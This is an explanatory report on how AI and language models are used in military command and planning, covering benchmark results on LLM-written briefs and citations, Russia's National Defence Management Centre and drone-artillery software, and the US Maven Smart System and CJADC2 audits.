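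Citations can make an answer look more reliable than it is. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) explains that a model may write a statement from memory and then attach a document that seems to fit. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that this happened with up to 57% of citations in RAG answers. Some of those statements may have been true, but the model did not get them from the cited documents.

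Stronger models do not necessarily solve this problem. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 generally had the highest official scores in a test on scientific questions, but scored only 0.417 out of 1 for how well the cited passages supported its answers. Small models that run on local computers might suit a secret network, but they can also cite badly. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested one on research papers and found that, even at its best, about 42% of its cited claims lacked support. Neither test used military documents.

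### Drafting briefs, summaries and orders

Before a staff compares plans, it carries out mission analysis. It reads the order from higher headquarters, the intelligence and the list of available forces, then works out its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks. Mistakes in this analysis can carry over into every later plan and order.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 LLMs, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, write briefs on fictional crises. Planning experts wrote ten crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 requirements for a good brief. Another LLM marked the briefs against those requirements. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which helps build Thunderforge, an American planning tool listed in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025).

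The best model met 62% of the requirements. Across the main group of 16 models, the briefs included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that a planner had to infer. About 60% of the failures were omissions. For example, one document named seven partner governments, but a brief mentioned only "willing regional partners", and an officer could read that brief without noticing any error.

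The models also overstated evidence. When a scenario allowed a known mistake about the facts, such as treating an unconfirmed report as certain, they made it 44% of the time.

The researchers did not ask human staffs to write briefs, so nobody knows whether a typical planning team would score above or below 62%. They estimate that a team takes a week or more to write a brief. Four trained planners who graded a sample of the models' briefs often disagreed, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

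Once a commander has chosen a plan, an LLM can turn it into an order by filling in a standard format with each unit's tasks, timings and supplies. Fixed checks can catch a missing time or a unit that appears in two places, but they cannot easily detect a plausible task that the commander never approved.

### Agents that call other software

An LLM can also work as an agent that chooses which programs to run and uses their results. If a commander asks where to send a squadron, the agent might search a database for open bases, run a flying-time calculator, check fuel stocks and draft the movement order. Using a calculator is safer than having the LLM estimate a distance, but the agent still has to enter the right figures.

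An early mistake by an AI agent can cause errors in later steps. If a database query fails and returns an empty list, the agent may report that no bases are available. If a task has six steps and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, all six will be right only about 74% of the time. Staff can find such errors more easily if the system records every query, input and result. They can also limit the damage by letting the agent read databases and draft orders, but not change records or send anything.

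### How much faster planning can get

According to CSIS, Russian military analysts found that when commanders planned and carried out missions, they spent over 55% of their time drafting, presenting and approving documents. Paperwork is therefore an obvious target for automation, but the Russian military's own text-processing tools are at an early research stage, according to Russian assessments.

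The remaining work limits the gain. If a task takes 100 hours, 55 of them on documents, making the paperwork five times faster cuts it to 11 hours. The other 45 hours stay the same, so the total falls to 56 hours, or 56% of its former length. Even instant paperwork would leave 45 hours and make the task only about 2.2 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law:

**new time ÷ old time = (1 − p) + p ÷ s**

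Here p is the share of work that the software speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes.

The realistic gain may be smaller because an LLM mainly speeds up drafting. Suppose drafting takes 30 of the 55 hours, and presenting and approving take the other 25. Making drafting five times faster would cut the total from 100 hours to 76. If officers then spent ten extra hours checking the drafts, the total would rise to 86. They could avoid the ten extra hours by checking only the statements in a draft, but to find omissions like those in MA-Bench, they have to go back to the original documents.

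## How does Russia's National Defence Management Centre work, and how much AI does it use?

Russia gives much of this work, from collecting reports to passing on orders, to a single headquarters in Moscow, the National Defence Management Centre (NDMC), also translated as the National Defence Control Centre. It began round-the-clock work on 1 December 2014. Officials and contractors have described computers there that would warn of wars and assist generals, but outsiders do not know which machine-learning tools, if any, the centre's staff use today. The best-documented Russian progress is in software that drone and artillery crews use at the front to find and hit targets.

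### What the centre does

Before 2014, Russia's leaders received separate reports from military intelligence, the foreign intelligence service, the interior ministry and the emergencies ministry. Leonid Ivashov, who heads a Russian research centre, said these reports took different forms and no single centre combined them, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Activates New Defense Management Center*. The defence ministry wanted the National Defence Management Centre (NDMC) to bring such information together. The General Staff's central command post became part of the NDMC in April 2014, several months before the official opening. The building stands on Moscow's Frunze embankment, and its designers intended it to survive a nuclear strike.

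The NDMC has three parts:

- The Centre for Control of Strategic Nuclear Forces controls the use of nuclear weapons.
- The Centre for Combat Control follows military and political developments abroad and inside Russia, assesses threats and controls the use of the armed forces.
- The Centre for Daily Activities works with other government bodies to meet the forces' everyday needs.

Within the General Staff, the Main Operations Directorate turns the leaders' decisions into orders and sends them to the troops. The NDMC then coordinates the work in real time, according to Waller and Gorenburg. Matching posts exist in each service, the regional commands, large formations, divisions and brigades.

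Russia has taken longer to connect these posts than to create them. In 2021 the Jamestown Foundation's *The Revolution in Russian Military Decision-Making* did not expect the NDMC to be fully linked to the lower command centres until about 2027. A brigade can have a command post on the organisation chart but no automatic data link to Moscow.

The centre's staff take a three-month course at the General Staff Academy. People from other ministries and agencies join them temporarily during combat operations. The centre has permanent links to civilian bodies, including the emergencies ministry's crisis centre, the state nuclear company Rosatom and the weather service Roshydromet.

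In peacetime, the centre's staff track training, readiness, budgets, construction, supplies, medical care, housing and the State Defence Order, the government's programme of arms purchases. Much of the centre's data therefore concerns Russia's own administration rather than an enemy.

A few public accounts describe the centre at work. According to Pavel Luzin's essay *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army*, written for the website Riddle, when Russia sent peacekeepers to Nagorno-Karabakh in autumn 2020, the centre's staff directly ran even the first leg of the trip, from a Volga-region base to an airfield. A local headquarters could presumably have handled that leg.

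Waller and Gorenburg report that analysts also credit the NDMC with a large part in Russia's military success during the Syrian civil war. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, said he briefed the defence minister on Syria every morning and evening, and the minister then reported to President Vladimir Putin. Once or twice a week the minister went in person, with documents, maps and video, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Software may have helped prepare those maps, but people chose what to show the president.

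### How sixteen stages became five

In the early 2000s, the Russian armed forces could not send digital messages through their command structure and relied on paper. After the war with Georgia in August 2008, the government began to reorganise that structure. In 2010 it created four large military districts, each of which became a joint strategic command during military operations.

The reform moved operational control from the heads of the individual services to the district commanders. Each commander could now direct almost all the forces in the district, except those that stayed under the General Staff, such as airborne troops and strategic missiles. Orders passed through five stages instead of 16, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The foundation describes this cut as part of the reorganisation, which began before the NDMC existed, and does not credit it to the NDMC or to AI.

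How much time this saves depends on how long an order spends at each remaining stage. In a hypothetical example, an order that spends half an hour at each of 16 stages takes eight hours to arrive. With five stages of the same length, it takes two and a half hours. But if each remaining headquarters has more units to direct and needs an hour and a half, the order takes seven and a half hours, only 30 minutes less than before.

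A shorter chain also does not help a commander who starts planning late. Western officers who worked with Russian troops in the Balkans noticed that Russian commanders gathered all the information they needed before planning, while NATO staffs tend to start planning as information arrives. The officers saw this on peacetime missions, so it may not describe every Russian headquarters in war.

In 2016 Major General I. A. Fedotov, a researcher at the General Staff Academy, complained that the branches of the armed forces still ran separate command channels after the reform.

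### The supercomputer that was supposed to forecast wars

Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, said in a December 2016 state television documentary about the NDMC that its supercomputer could compare current events with past conflicts, such as NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. If the computer calculated that a new situation was 90% similar, Russia would treat this as a threat and take measures, according to the state news agency TASS. Shoigu added that the military was using less than half of the computer's capacity.

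Reports usually put the supercomputer's speed at 16 petaflops, or 16 million billion calculations a second, and its storage at 236 petabytes, but neither figure is an independent measurement. ict.az's *A new supercomputer has been developed in Russia* (2017) takes both from the Russian magazine Open Systems. RT's *Army's brain* attributes the storage figure to Rossiya 24, which showed the documentary.

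Even if the figure of 16 petaflops is correct, that speed is no longer exceptional. The June 2026 TOP500 list, which ranks computers by their measured speed on a standard mathematical problem, placed a US Navy machine with 10.3 petaflops 181st. A machine that reached 16 petaflops on the same test would rank somewhat higher.

Computing power also does not guarantee a correct forecast, and 90% similarity does not mean a 90% chance of war. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 military build-ups lead to war, and a program flags 90% of those but also 10% of the harmless ones, such as exercises. It would give 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so about 16% of its warnings would be right.

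Shoigu's remarks are reasonable evidence that the ministry had a large computer and wanted to use it for warning. They do little to show that the computer could forecast wars, because he described a hypothetical case and offered no earlier prediction that anyone could check.

### The upgrade by RTI

The next claim about the centre came from Pavel Laptayev, chief executive of the Russian contractor RTI, in an interview that most likely dates from January 2020. He said RTI had a big contract to upgrade the NDMC, which included special software with elements of AI. The military did not plan to hand decisions to AI, Laptayev said, according to TASS's *AI to assist Russian military brass in decision-making, says hi-tech manufacturer*. The software would show officers which forces were available and what was happening in the units below them.

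That goal is modest, because a program that shows where units are and what they have is closer to a common operational picture than to software that proposes plans. The interview is good evidence that RTI had the contract, but not that the company delivered the software or that officers use it.

Laptayev also said that RTI was switching the centre to Russian software and processors. In 2014 Lieutenant General Andrei Kartapolov, then head of the Main Operations Directorate, said that all of the centre's components were Russian-made. Unless the centre added foreign equipment in between, Kartapolov was wrong, which is one reason to be careful with official descriptions of the centre's technology.

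### The automated command and control system

Russia's larger ambition is the automated command and control system (ACCS), a single digital system that would connect sensors, headquarters and weapons at every level. It would continuously collect data and display them on officers' screens. It would also check and pass on orders, alerts and target data, and record events as they happen. CSIS compares the idea to the American plan to link forces across all the services.

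Russian military writers want AI that can forecast battles. In this design, that AI is an "intelligent component" that draws on all the data in the wider system, and the commander would still make the decisions. CSIS found the design in material from the defence ministry and other military institutions. It warns that public information gives only a limited basis for judging how much of the design exists, so the component is best treated as a concept for now.

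The ministry's groundwork is more visible. Since the early 2000s, it has written standards for the terms, equipment and data formats its command systems should use. In 2013 it chose Astra Linux, a Russian operating system, as their common platform. Common standards make programs easier to connect but do not provide the programs or data.

In November 2019 the ministry announced a tool that sounded much more finished, the combat control information system (ISBU in Russian). It was meant to collect data on troops, the enemy, roads, weather, fuel and ammunition, and give a commander several ranked plans within seconds. The commander could set the ranking to favour a quick result, low losses or low use of supplies. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Moscow Showcases Breakthrough in Automated Command and Control* reports that the ministry had tried the system that September in the exercise Tsentr 2019. A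 related system, Akatsiya-M, was said to exchange information with the NDMC in real time, and the ministry had set aside more than 21 billion roubles (about $330 million) to buy it.

Viktor Murakhovsky, who edits a Russian arms magazine, said the software's main task was to automate calculations and communications. Officers had previously collected and analysed the data almost by hand. A program can calculate fuel and ammunition needs without machine learning, so ISBU could save a lot of time and still contain little AI. The ministry's evidence came from its own exercise, and there is no published comparison of the plans officers made with and without the software.

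### How mature is Russian military AI?

Assessments by Russian military specialists are more cautious than the announcements. The specialists rate AI by technology readiness level, a widely used nine-step scale of how close a technology is to practical use. The table shows what the steps usually mean and where the Russian assessments place military AI, as CSIS reported in 2026.

| Levels | Usual meaning | Russian military AI |
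|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Researchers establish the principle and show in experiments that it can work | Text analysis |
| 4–5 | Engineers test the main parts together, first in a laboratory and then in realistic conditions | None named |
| 6–7 | A prototype works in realistic conditions and then in the field | Some analysis of images, sound and other sensor data |
| 8–9 | The finished system passes its tests and then works in real operations | Some analysis of images, sound and other sensor data |

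The range from 6 to 9 covers everything from a prototype in a trial to a product that soldiers use in combat. The scale measures how far development has gone, not how accurate the product is, so a program at level 9 can still miss camouflaged vehicles.

Image analysis is ahead partly because the war provides plenty of footage and quick feedback. If a program guides a drone to the wrong object, the operator can see the mistake on the video. Russian developers can also use a shared toolkit, Platform-GNS, to prepare data and then train and test image-recognition programs without writing code. Its makers give it free to defence companies, ministry organisations and educational institutions.

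A national command centre needs text analysis because many reports, requests and orders arrive as text. According to Russian assessments, software for organising documents by meaning, searching them in context and drafting useful advice is still at an early research stage. CSIS found that the Russian armed forces had no certified AI text tools in operational use, even though paperwork takes more than half of commanders' planning time.

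A lack of certified tools does not rule out informal use. Russian developers already adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and run them on their own computers. According to CSIS, they have adapted models including Mistral, Llama and Qwen for military purposes. CSIS also expects the armed forces to copy Russian companies, many of which were combining language models with their own document stores by mid-2025. This forecast is about the armed forces in general and does not show that the NDMC has such a system.

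Slow data collection holds back all of these projects. Before Russian developers build a command system, officials carry out an "informational survey" to find out what its users need and which other systems it must connect to. They still rely heavily on paper questionnaires sent to many organisations. The answers often arrive late or incomplete, so design work starts without them. Several bodies also hold overlapping data without a clear division of responsibility, which leads to duplicates and contradictions. A forecasting program that used all of these data would also take in their errors.

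CSIS puts much of the blame on Soviet-era state research institutes that are better at building missiles than software. Low pay may be part of the problem. Luzin found that the defence ministry's main institute for command systems was advertising for a researcher in applied mathematics at 30,000–40,000 roubles a month, or about $404–538.

To improve its position, the ministry opened an AI laboratory at its ERA technology park in 2019 and created a department for AI in 2021, according to *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, a study by DAIO, a German research group on military AI. The department was to keep a database of promising technologies, and projects that passed its review were to go to ERA for testing. In July 2022 the government adopted a concept for weapons that use AI, but the document appears to be classified.

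### What the war in Ukraine revealed

Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, some Western analysts expected Russia's command system to be very fast. In 2019 Eurasia Daily Monitor concluded that Russian military decision-making had moved ahead of NATO's and that the gap would grow. The Jamestown Foundation, which publishes that journal, described a revolution in Russian decision-making in 2021, but also called the NDMC a work in progress. Luzin was more sceptical and pointed to incompatible systems, poorly trained officers and paperwork that slowed the handling of classified information.

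The 2019 conclusion relied heavily on the Tsentr 2019 exercise. Systems tested there included the Unified Tactical-Level Control System, which was supposed to give ground troops a live picture of the battlefield. According to CSIS, reports from the field described unreliable data links, uneven use across units and little resistance to electronic jamming. A peacetime exercise can hide such faults if the jamming is lighter than in war.

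There were also problems higher up, where no single officer commanded the operation in the first phase of the invasion. Waller and Gorenburg explain that the General Staff had to coordinate several district headquarters, each fighting its own part of the war. Putin later appointed overall commanders, and in January 2023 Gerasimov took charge of the operation while remaining chief of the General Staff. The district commanders have kept a major influence on the groups of forces in Ukraine, according to the American defence publication War on the Rocks.

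A national centre with real-time links therefore did not give Russia a unified command at the start of the war. This is only indirect evidence about the NDMC, because little is public about its work in Ukraine. Its staff may have passed on information quickly and accurately to leaders who had chosen a bad plan or a confused chain of command.

At the front, Russian troops turned to civilian software. They used AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, to mark targets and share coordinates, and Discord, a chat service for video gamers, to stream drone footage and coordinate attacks. Russian authorities banned Discord in 2024, although many units continued to use it. In early 2025, a version of AlpineQuest with hidden spyware copied users' locations and files.

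Drones made the need for better software urgent. Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, a deputy head of Russia's unmanned forces, said that drones carried out up to 80% of all fire missions. Yet in early 2025 Russian military scholars wrote that the ministry still had no full-scale system for managing drones. They estimated that Russia was one and a half to two years behind Ukraine, which had already fielded its Delta system. According to CSIS, Russian leaders responded by shifting their effort from the comprehensive ACCS to narrower battlefield tools.

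### Glaz/Groza and Svod

The most widely used of these tools is Glaz/Groza, a set of programs whose names mean "eye" and "thunderstorm". It connects drone operators with artillery crews in four steps:

1. A drone operator places a crosshair on a target and clicks. Glaz works out the target's coordinates from the drone's flight data.
2. The target appears on a teammate's tablet. Groza uses stored firing tables to calculate the range, direction and angle for the gun.
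3. The officer who directs the fire sends these figures to the gun crew.
4. The drone operator marks where the first round landed, and Groza calculates a correction.

CSIS reports that this process has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. Little of the process requires AI. A person still finds the target, and most of the time saved comes from replacing spoken reports and manual map work with automatic calculations. Unknown developers appear to have created the software in 2023, and by August 2025 drone and artillery units were using it routinely. Newer versions also let units reserve radio frequencies, because Russian drone teams were regularly jamming one another.

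Svod is the ministry's own attempt to give tactical units a shared picture. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced it in August 2025. Officials said they planned field trials that autumn, followed by mass production and use in all operational units. CSIS could not tell whether Svod was a new system or a reworked version of earlier projects. The evidence for Svod is of an official plan, which is weaker than the evidence that Glaz/Groza is in routine use.

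### A database of drone operators

The same leadership has also started to address the shortage of good data. In mid-2025 Belousov ordered a single database of the losses that Russian drones inflict on the enemy. The ministry released a video in late August of Belousov visiting the command post of the "Centre" group of forces. Officers there said they had set up the database and showed software that automatically collected and analysed reports from drone operators.

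The system links each operator's footage to a personal identification number. Instructors can see whether an operator is improving, analysts can compare tactics, and developers can use the recordings to train AI models. In September 2025 the ministry convened a technical council to develop a unified system for managing drone missions. CSIS thinks the video was probably propaganda in part, so it is better evidence of what the ministry is building than of how well the technology works.

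The link between numbers and footage makes it harder for an operator to take credit for someone else's strike, but it does not reveal whether a burning tank was already a wreck or whether the target was a decoy. CSIS's claim that the link leaves no opportunity to falsify results therefore seems too strong. The recordings are also limited as training data because they show the targets that operators found, while well-hidden vehicles may never be labelled. A model trained on them may learn to recognise only the easier targets.

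## What has the United States built for its national and regional commands?

The United States spreads command across several headquarters instead of using a single one like the one in Moscow. The National Military Command Center (NMCC) and the Joint Staff inform national leaders and relay their decisions, while 11 combatant commands run operations. A better computer in the Pentagon would do little for commanders in Florida or Hawaii, so shared software matters more than any one building. The main example is the Maven Smart System (MSS), which Palantir built.

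CSIS lists the Joint Staff among the system's users but does not describe what the NMCC's watch officers do with it. Most public evidence is about the combatant commands, especially Central Command.

### From drone video to a shared platform

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find, label and follow objects and people in images and video, mostly from drones and satellites. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employees protested against military AI work. Palantir, which makes software for combining data, joined soon afterwards and has been the main contractor since.

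The project began under the Pentagon's intelligence undersecretary. In 2022 the Biden administration divided most of it between two organisations. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images, produced the computer vision models. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) paid for the MSS licences and managed the functions that handle text. In October 2022 an official complained that Congress was holding up the move (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*).

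"Maven" now refers both to the wider programme, which includes the target-recognition algorithms, and to MSS, where staff see the results on a map with other data. Palantir stated in 2024 that Maven had become a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own funding, at the NGA in 2023. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* reported that MSS itself was not due to get that status until 2026.

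### What a user sees and does

CSIS pieced together how MSS works from the Pentagon's public demonstrations, interviews and Palantir documents. A strike goes through six steps:

1. The software collects data from many sources and puts them on one map. Industry sources say that Central Command's version now uses significantly more than the 179 sources it had in 2024.
2. A computer vision model finds a possible target in live satellite or drone video and draws a yellow box around it.
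3. A person checks the model's label.
4. The user selects the target. The software proposes and ranks weapons that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. The user orders the strike in the same program.
6. The user watches the result through drone or satellite feeds.

Palantir's documentation also lists "target management" as a basic function, but CSIS does not describe how the target list works.

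The ranking in step 4 depends on which measure matters most. Suppose a drone could strike in 5 minutes but has only 10 minutes of fuel left, while a fighter needs 12 minutes and can stay for an hour. The drone is the better choice for a parked launcher, and the fighter is better if the launcher might drive away. Time, distance and fuel describe the weapon, so they cannot show whether the yellow box is around the right vehicle. The user checks that in step 3. The demonstrations show how users do this, but not how often they miss a wrong label.

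Most of the saving seems to come from joining steps that staff used to do in separate programs. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, said in March 2026 that the work had needed eight or nine systems and that people had moved detections between them by hand. In September he said that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Both counts are approximate, but they fit the "swivel chair" work that congressional auditors at GAO described.

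It is less clear how far commands use MSS to give orders. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that software for understanding a situation and software for commanding forces are "two fundamentally different things". The official thought commands might later carry out targeting directly from MSS, although the Pentagon's demonstrations already showed a user ordering a strike. Some commands may use features that others do not. A Pentagon official did not answer directly when a reporter asked in summer 2026 whether every command could use the latest technology in MSS, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*.

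### What the language models add

LLMs let MSS users work with text and ask questions in ordinary language. Most of the public detail comes from Palantir, as the table shows.

| Tool or feature | What it is for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Threads | Analysing documents that a user uploads | Unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed |
| Maven Agent Studio | Providing assistants that can use an organisation's own information and tools | The same documents |
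| Maven Logic | Building and testing LLM functions without writing code | The same documents |
| Machine-assisted disclosure | Tracking the rules on sharing with foreign partners, handling requests and sending out approved material | The same documents |
| Questions about a battle, answered with proposed courses of action | Helping an analyst choose and start a plan | A 2023 Palantir demonstration of planned features |
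| Questions about detections from other companies' software | Finding patterns and suggesting next steps | A Palantir blog post from March 2026 |

The documents are good evidence that the first four tools exist, but not that officers rely on them or that the tools' answers are accurate. Threads and Agent Studio do the kind of document search and agent work that caused errors, such as unsupported citations, in the tests described earlier.

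Machine-assisted disclosure may be the most useful of these tools for working with allies. Before American staff share intelligence, they must find out which countries may see it, and that process is notoriously slow. An LLM that searches the rules could save hours. But it cannot loosen a rule that is too strict, and if it retrieves an outdated rule, staff could give a partner something they should have withheld.

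Some evidence comes from people outside Palantir. Sean Batir, who was chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA until 2025, told the journalist Katrina Manson that LLMs can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and find patterns in thousands of detections. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that LLMs made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together these would make it 50 times faster, but no published test accompanies the official's claim.

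Anthropic's Claude was the first LLM to power these tools, but the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to stop using Claude after a dispute over contract terms. When CSIS wrote in 2026, it was unclear which companies' models would replace Claude in MSS.

### How far MSS has spread

The US Army awarded Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract for MSS in May 2024. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported that the contract would extend the software to thousands of users at five combatant commands: Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Transportation Command.

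That August, General Gregory Guillot, who leads Northern Command, said he wanted to use the same software as neighbouring commands to exchange live data on targets, supplies and the general situation, and to "eliminate the lines on the map that separate combatant commands", according to Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform*. Two weeks earlier, two Russian and two Chinese bombers had flown together near Alaska, the kind of flight that can start in one command's area and end in another's.

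By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). NATO bought a version for its headquarters in 2025, and CSIS lists NATO allies among Maven's users.

MSS reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, put the total at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Palantir claims that the number has doubled every six months for more than two years. At that rate, 20,000 users would become about 50,000 after eight months and 127,000 after 16, so the claim roughly fits the official figures.

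Mazol linked the latest growth to the war with Iran. The war may have brought in new users, but these rounded totals do not show that it sped up growth. The number of users grew about two and a half times in the eight months before January and only about doubled in the eight months after.

More people will soon be able to have MSS accounts. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that on 1 October 2026 the Marine Corps extended its licence to allow accounts for authorised personnel at every level of the units it covers. These numbers are a poor guide to how much work people do in MSS, because a marine who opens an account and never returns could still add to the total.

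Spending plans have grown too. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract ceiling, the most the government can order under the contract, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. For the 2027 financial year, the Pentagon asked for more than $1.5 billion to expand access to MSS. That is slightly more than it requested for the 2025 financial year for everything it counted as part of its larger plan to connect the armed forces. CSIS's figure for 2027 is $2.3 billion, but that includes the Joint Fires Network, a separate system for managing strikes.

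The Pentagon may not be able to buy enough computing power. Mazol said it cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data. It has therefore asked Congress to fund government-owned centres under a programme called AI Arsenal.

### The memo of 9 March 2026

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg signed a memo ordering officials to make MSS a programme of record by the end of September. The change was meant to make MSS a lasting part of the armed forces, with its own line in the budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan.

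Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that the new status would push the services to organise training and maintenance. But she also thought MSS had grown so quickly because it had little structure, and worried that a formal programme might slow innovation. Both could happen, because the same rules that guarantee a trained operator in every headquarters can also delay software changes that commanders want quickly.

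Feinberg also gave the CDAO 30 days to take over running MSS from the NGA. This made the office that paid for the software responsible for running it as well, although the NGA appeared to keep its own part of Maven. Feinberg asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, for a plan to speed up the wider effort to connect the forces. Michael was to consider putting one manager in charge of that effort and moving MSS into a new office under that manager.

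It is not clear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. Harper reported eight days before the end of the month that officials had been ordered to make the change, and DefenseScoop did not confirm in its late November coverage that they had finished.

### The larger aim and what the auditors found

That wider effort is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the American aim of linking sensors, headquarters and weapons across the services and with allies. It is a concept rather than a single system. The Pentagon adopted it in 2019 and added "Combined" to the name in 2023 to include foreign partners.

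Officials first described the goal of CJADC2 as connecting every sensor to every shooter. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely see that idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. In October 2024, the team in charge of CJADC2 listed 12 things its systems should be able to do, including tracking targets continuously, generating courses of action and choosing among them, sending orders to subordinate commanders, and sharing data with allies.

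Officials announced the first working CJADC2 capability in February 2024 (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say*). Fourteen months later, GAO found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide spending on CJADC2 or track its progress. Both accounts can be true, because part of a system can work before anyone has decided how to measure the whole. But without such a measure, Congress can learn little from an announced milestone about how much work remains.

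GAO's auditors interviewed officials from all 11 combatant commands. Staff at several of them could not explain how their own projects contributed to CJADC2. The commands had been buying or building largely separate tools:

- Indo-Pacific Command used the Joint Fires Network to plan strikes.
- Northern Command had an AI-based system to help it anticipate and monitor threats.
- Transportation Command had a dashboard for logistics.
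- Special Operations Command had its own common operational picture.

The Army, Navy and Air Force also ran their own projects to connect their forces. Each tool may have suited the people who ordered it, but GAO warned that continuing to work separately would make CJADC2 slower and less efficient to build, and that it might not succeed at all.

Some experiments produced useful results. The CDAO had held 12 Global Information Dominance Experiments, roughly one every three months, which used live data on working networks. Central Command told the auditors that tools from one event let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. In another case, the CDAO joined two large data systems so that planners could see at once whether a plan would run into supply problems. Before that, they combined information from operations and logistics staff in documents and slides.

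But other headquarters often did not hear about such results. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps produced 62 software updates in ten months during a deployment, and its officers said other units would struggle to copy their approach because nobody had written guidelines for it. The corps processed 55 targets a day in one operation, and its officials believed that more advanced AI might eventually raise this to 5,000, or about one every 17 seconds around the clock. The higher figure was their hope and did not come from a test.

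Data rules also caused problems. GAO found that intelligence agencies and combatant commands manage data in different ways. The military departments can set the classification level of their data, but cannot arrange all the transfers between levels that other users need. CJADC2's leaders told GAO that they lacked the authority to solve such problems.

### The Pentagon's reply and later audits

The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to share lessons from experiments and to address the main obstacles. It only partly accepted the recommendation for a framework, replying that the secretary could judge progress through an existing process for managing related programmes as a group. GAO agreed that this could largely work, but said the Pentagon had not fully applied the process to CJADC2 and would still need clear guidance and measures.

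GAO still listed all three recommendations as open in July 2026, meaning that its auditors had not confirmed that the Pentagon had carried them out, though the Pentagon may have done some of the work. The Watch (2026), Northern Command's magazine, gives a much more favourable account, in which CJADC2 moved from experiments to developing operational capabilities in 2025. That account still describes development, so it does not contradict GAO's finding that the work was unfinished.

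Later audits cover parts of the same effort. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025) covered one of five areas of work in the CJADC2 plan, and its findings on sharing with partners appear earlier. *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army Network Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in August 2026 GAO asked the Army for a detailed fielding schedule and a long-term cost estimate for its new battlefield command network. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), citing another GAO review, reports that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

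### Dependence on one supplier

Putting every command on MSS could solve some of the problems GAO found, because staff would retype less data and buy fewer overlapping tools. It would also make the armed forces more dependent on Palantir. Officials from several organisations told GAO that they feared becoming locked in to one supplier, because the CDAO was using AI software from a single contractor, which GAO did not name, in its experiments. Lock-in can be expensive if the supplier raises its licence prices or the customer decides to switch.

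A Marine Corps message describes MSS as "government-owned, contractor-operated" commercial software that contains the Pentagon's own data. Yet Stanley told a conference in September 2026 that he would generally rather pay to license software than own it, according to Defense One. Owning the data would make it easier to leave Palantir, but the commands would still need to rebuild their connections to each source and retrain their staff, and a replacement would need security approval. Stanley said it could take 18 months to go from inviting proposals to allowing software onto a network.

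The CDAO has tried to keep other companies involved. In May 2024 it announced Open DAGIR, an initiative to buy applications from different companies and run them on shared infrastructure. Palantir says MSS can work with other companies' software and with LLMs from several suppliers. These measures would let the Pentagon replace an application or a model inside MSS, but replacing the underlying platform would be much harder. The former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if MSS became the platform that all the others depend on, it could lock the Pentagon in for a decade.

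In August 2026, *Pentagon memo directs $244m to Palantir with no competition* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a leaked memo that directed up to $243.9 million to Palantir. The memo cited none of the legal grounds for skipping a competition.

### Who runs the programme now

By early August 2026 the Pentagon had appointed Colonel Molly Solsbury, an Army intelligence officer with special operations experience, as director of the MSS programme. Anonymous sources told DefenseScoop that she was leading work on a possible new office for command and control. They also said the Pentagon had disclosed little about recent progress at the combatant commands.

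On 13 November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In September, President Donald Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new name does not mean the office has a more capable kind of AI, and the office said its existing programmes would continue.

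Less than two weeks later, an anonymous source said Solsbury no longer ran the MSS programme, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running it. The office's website used to list more of its officials but now names only Stanley and his deputy, Andy Mapes.

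## How does China want to use AI in a high command that answers to one leader?

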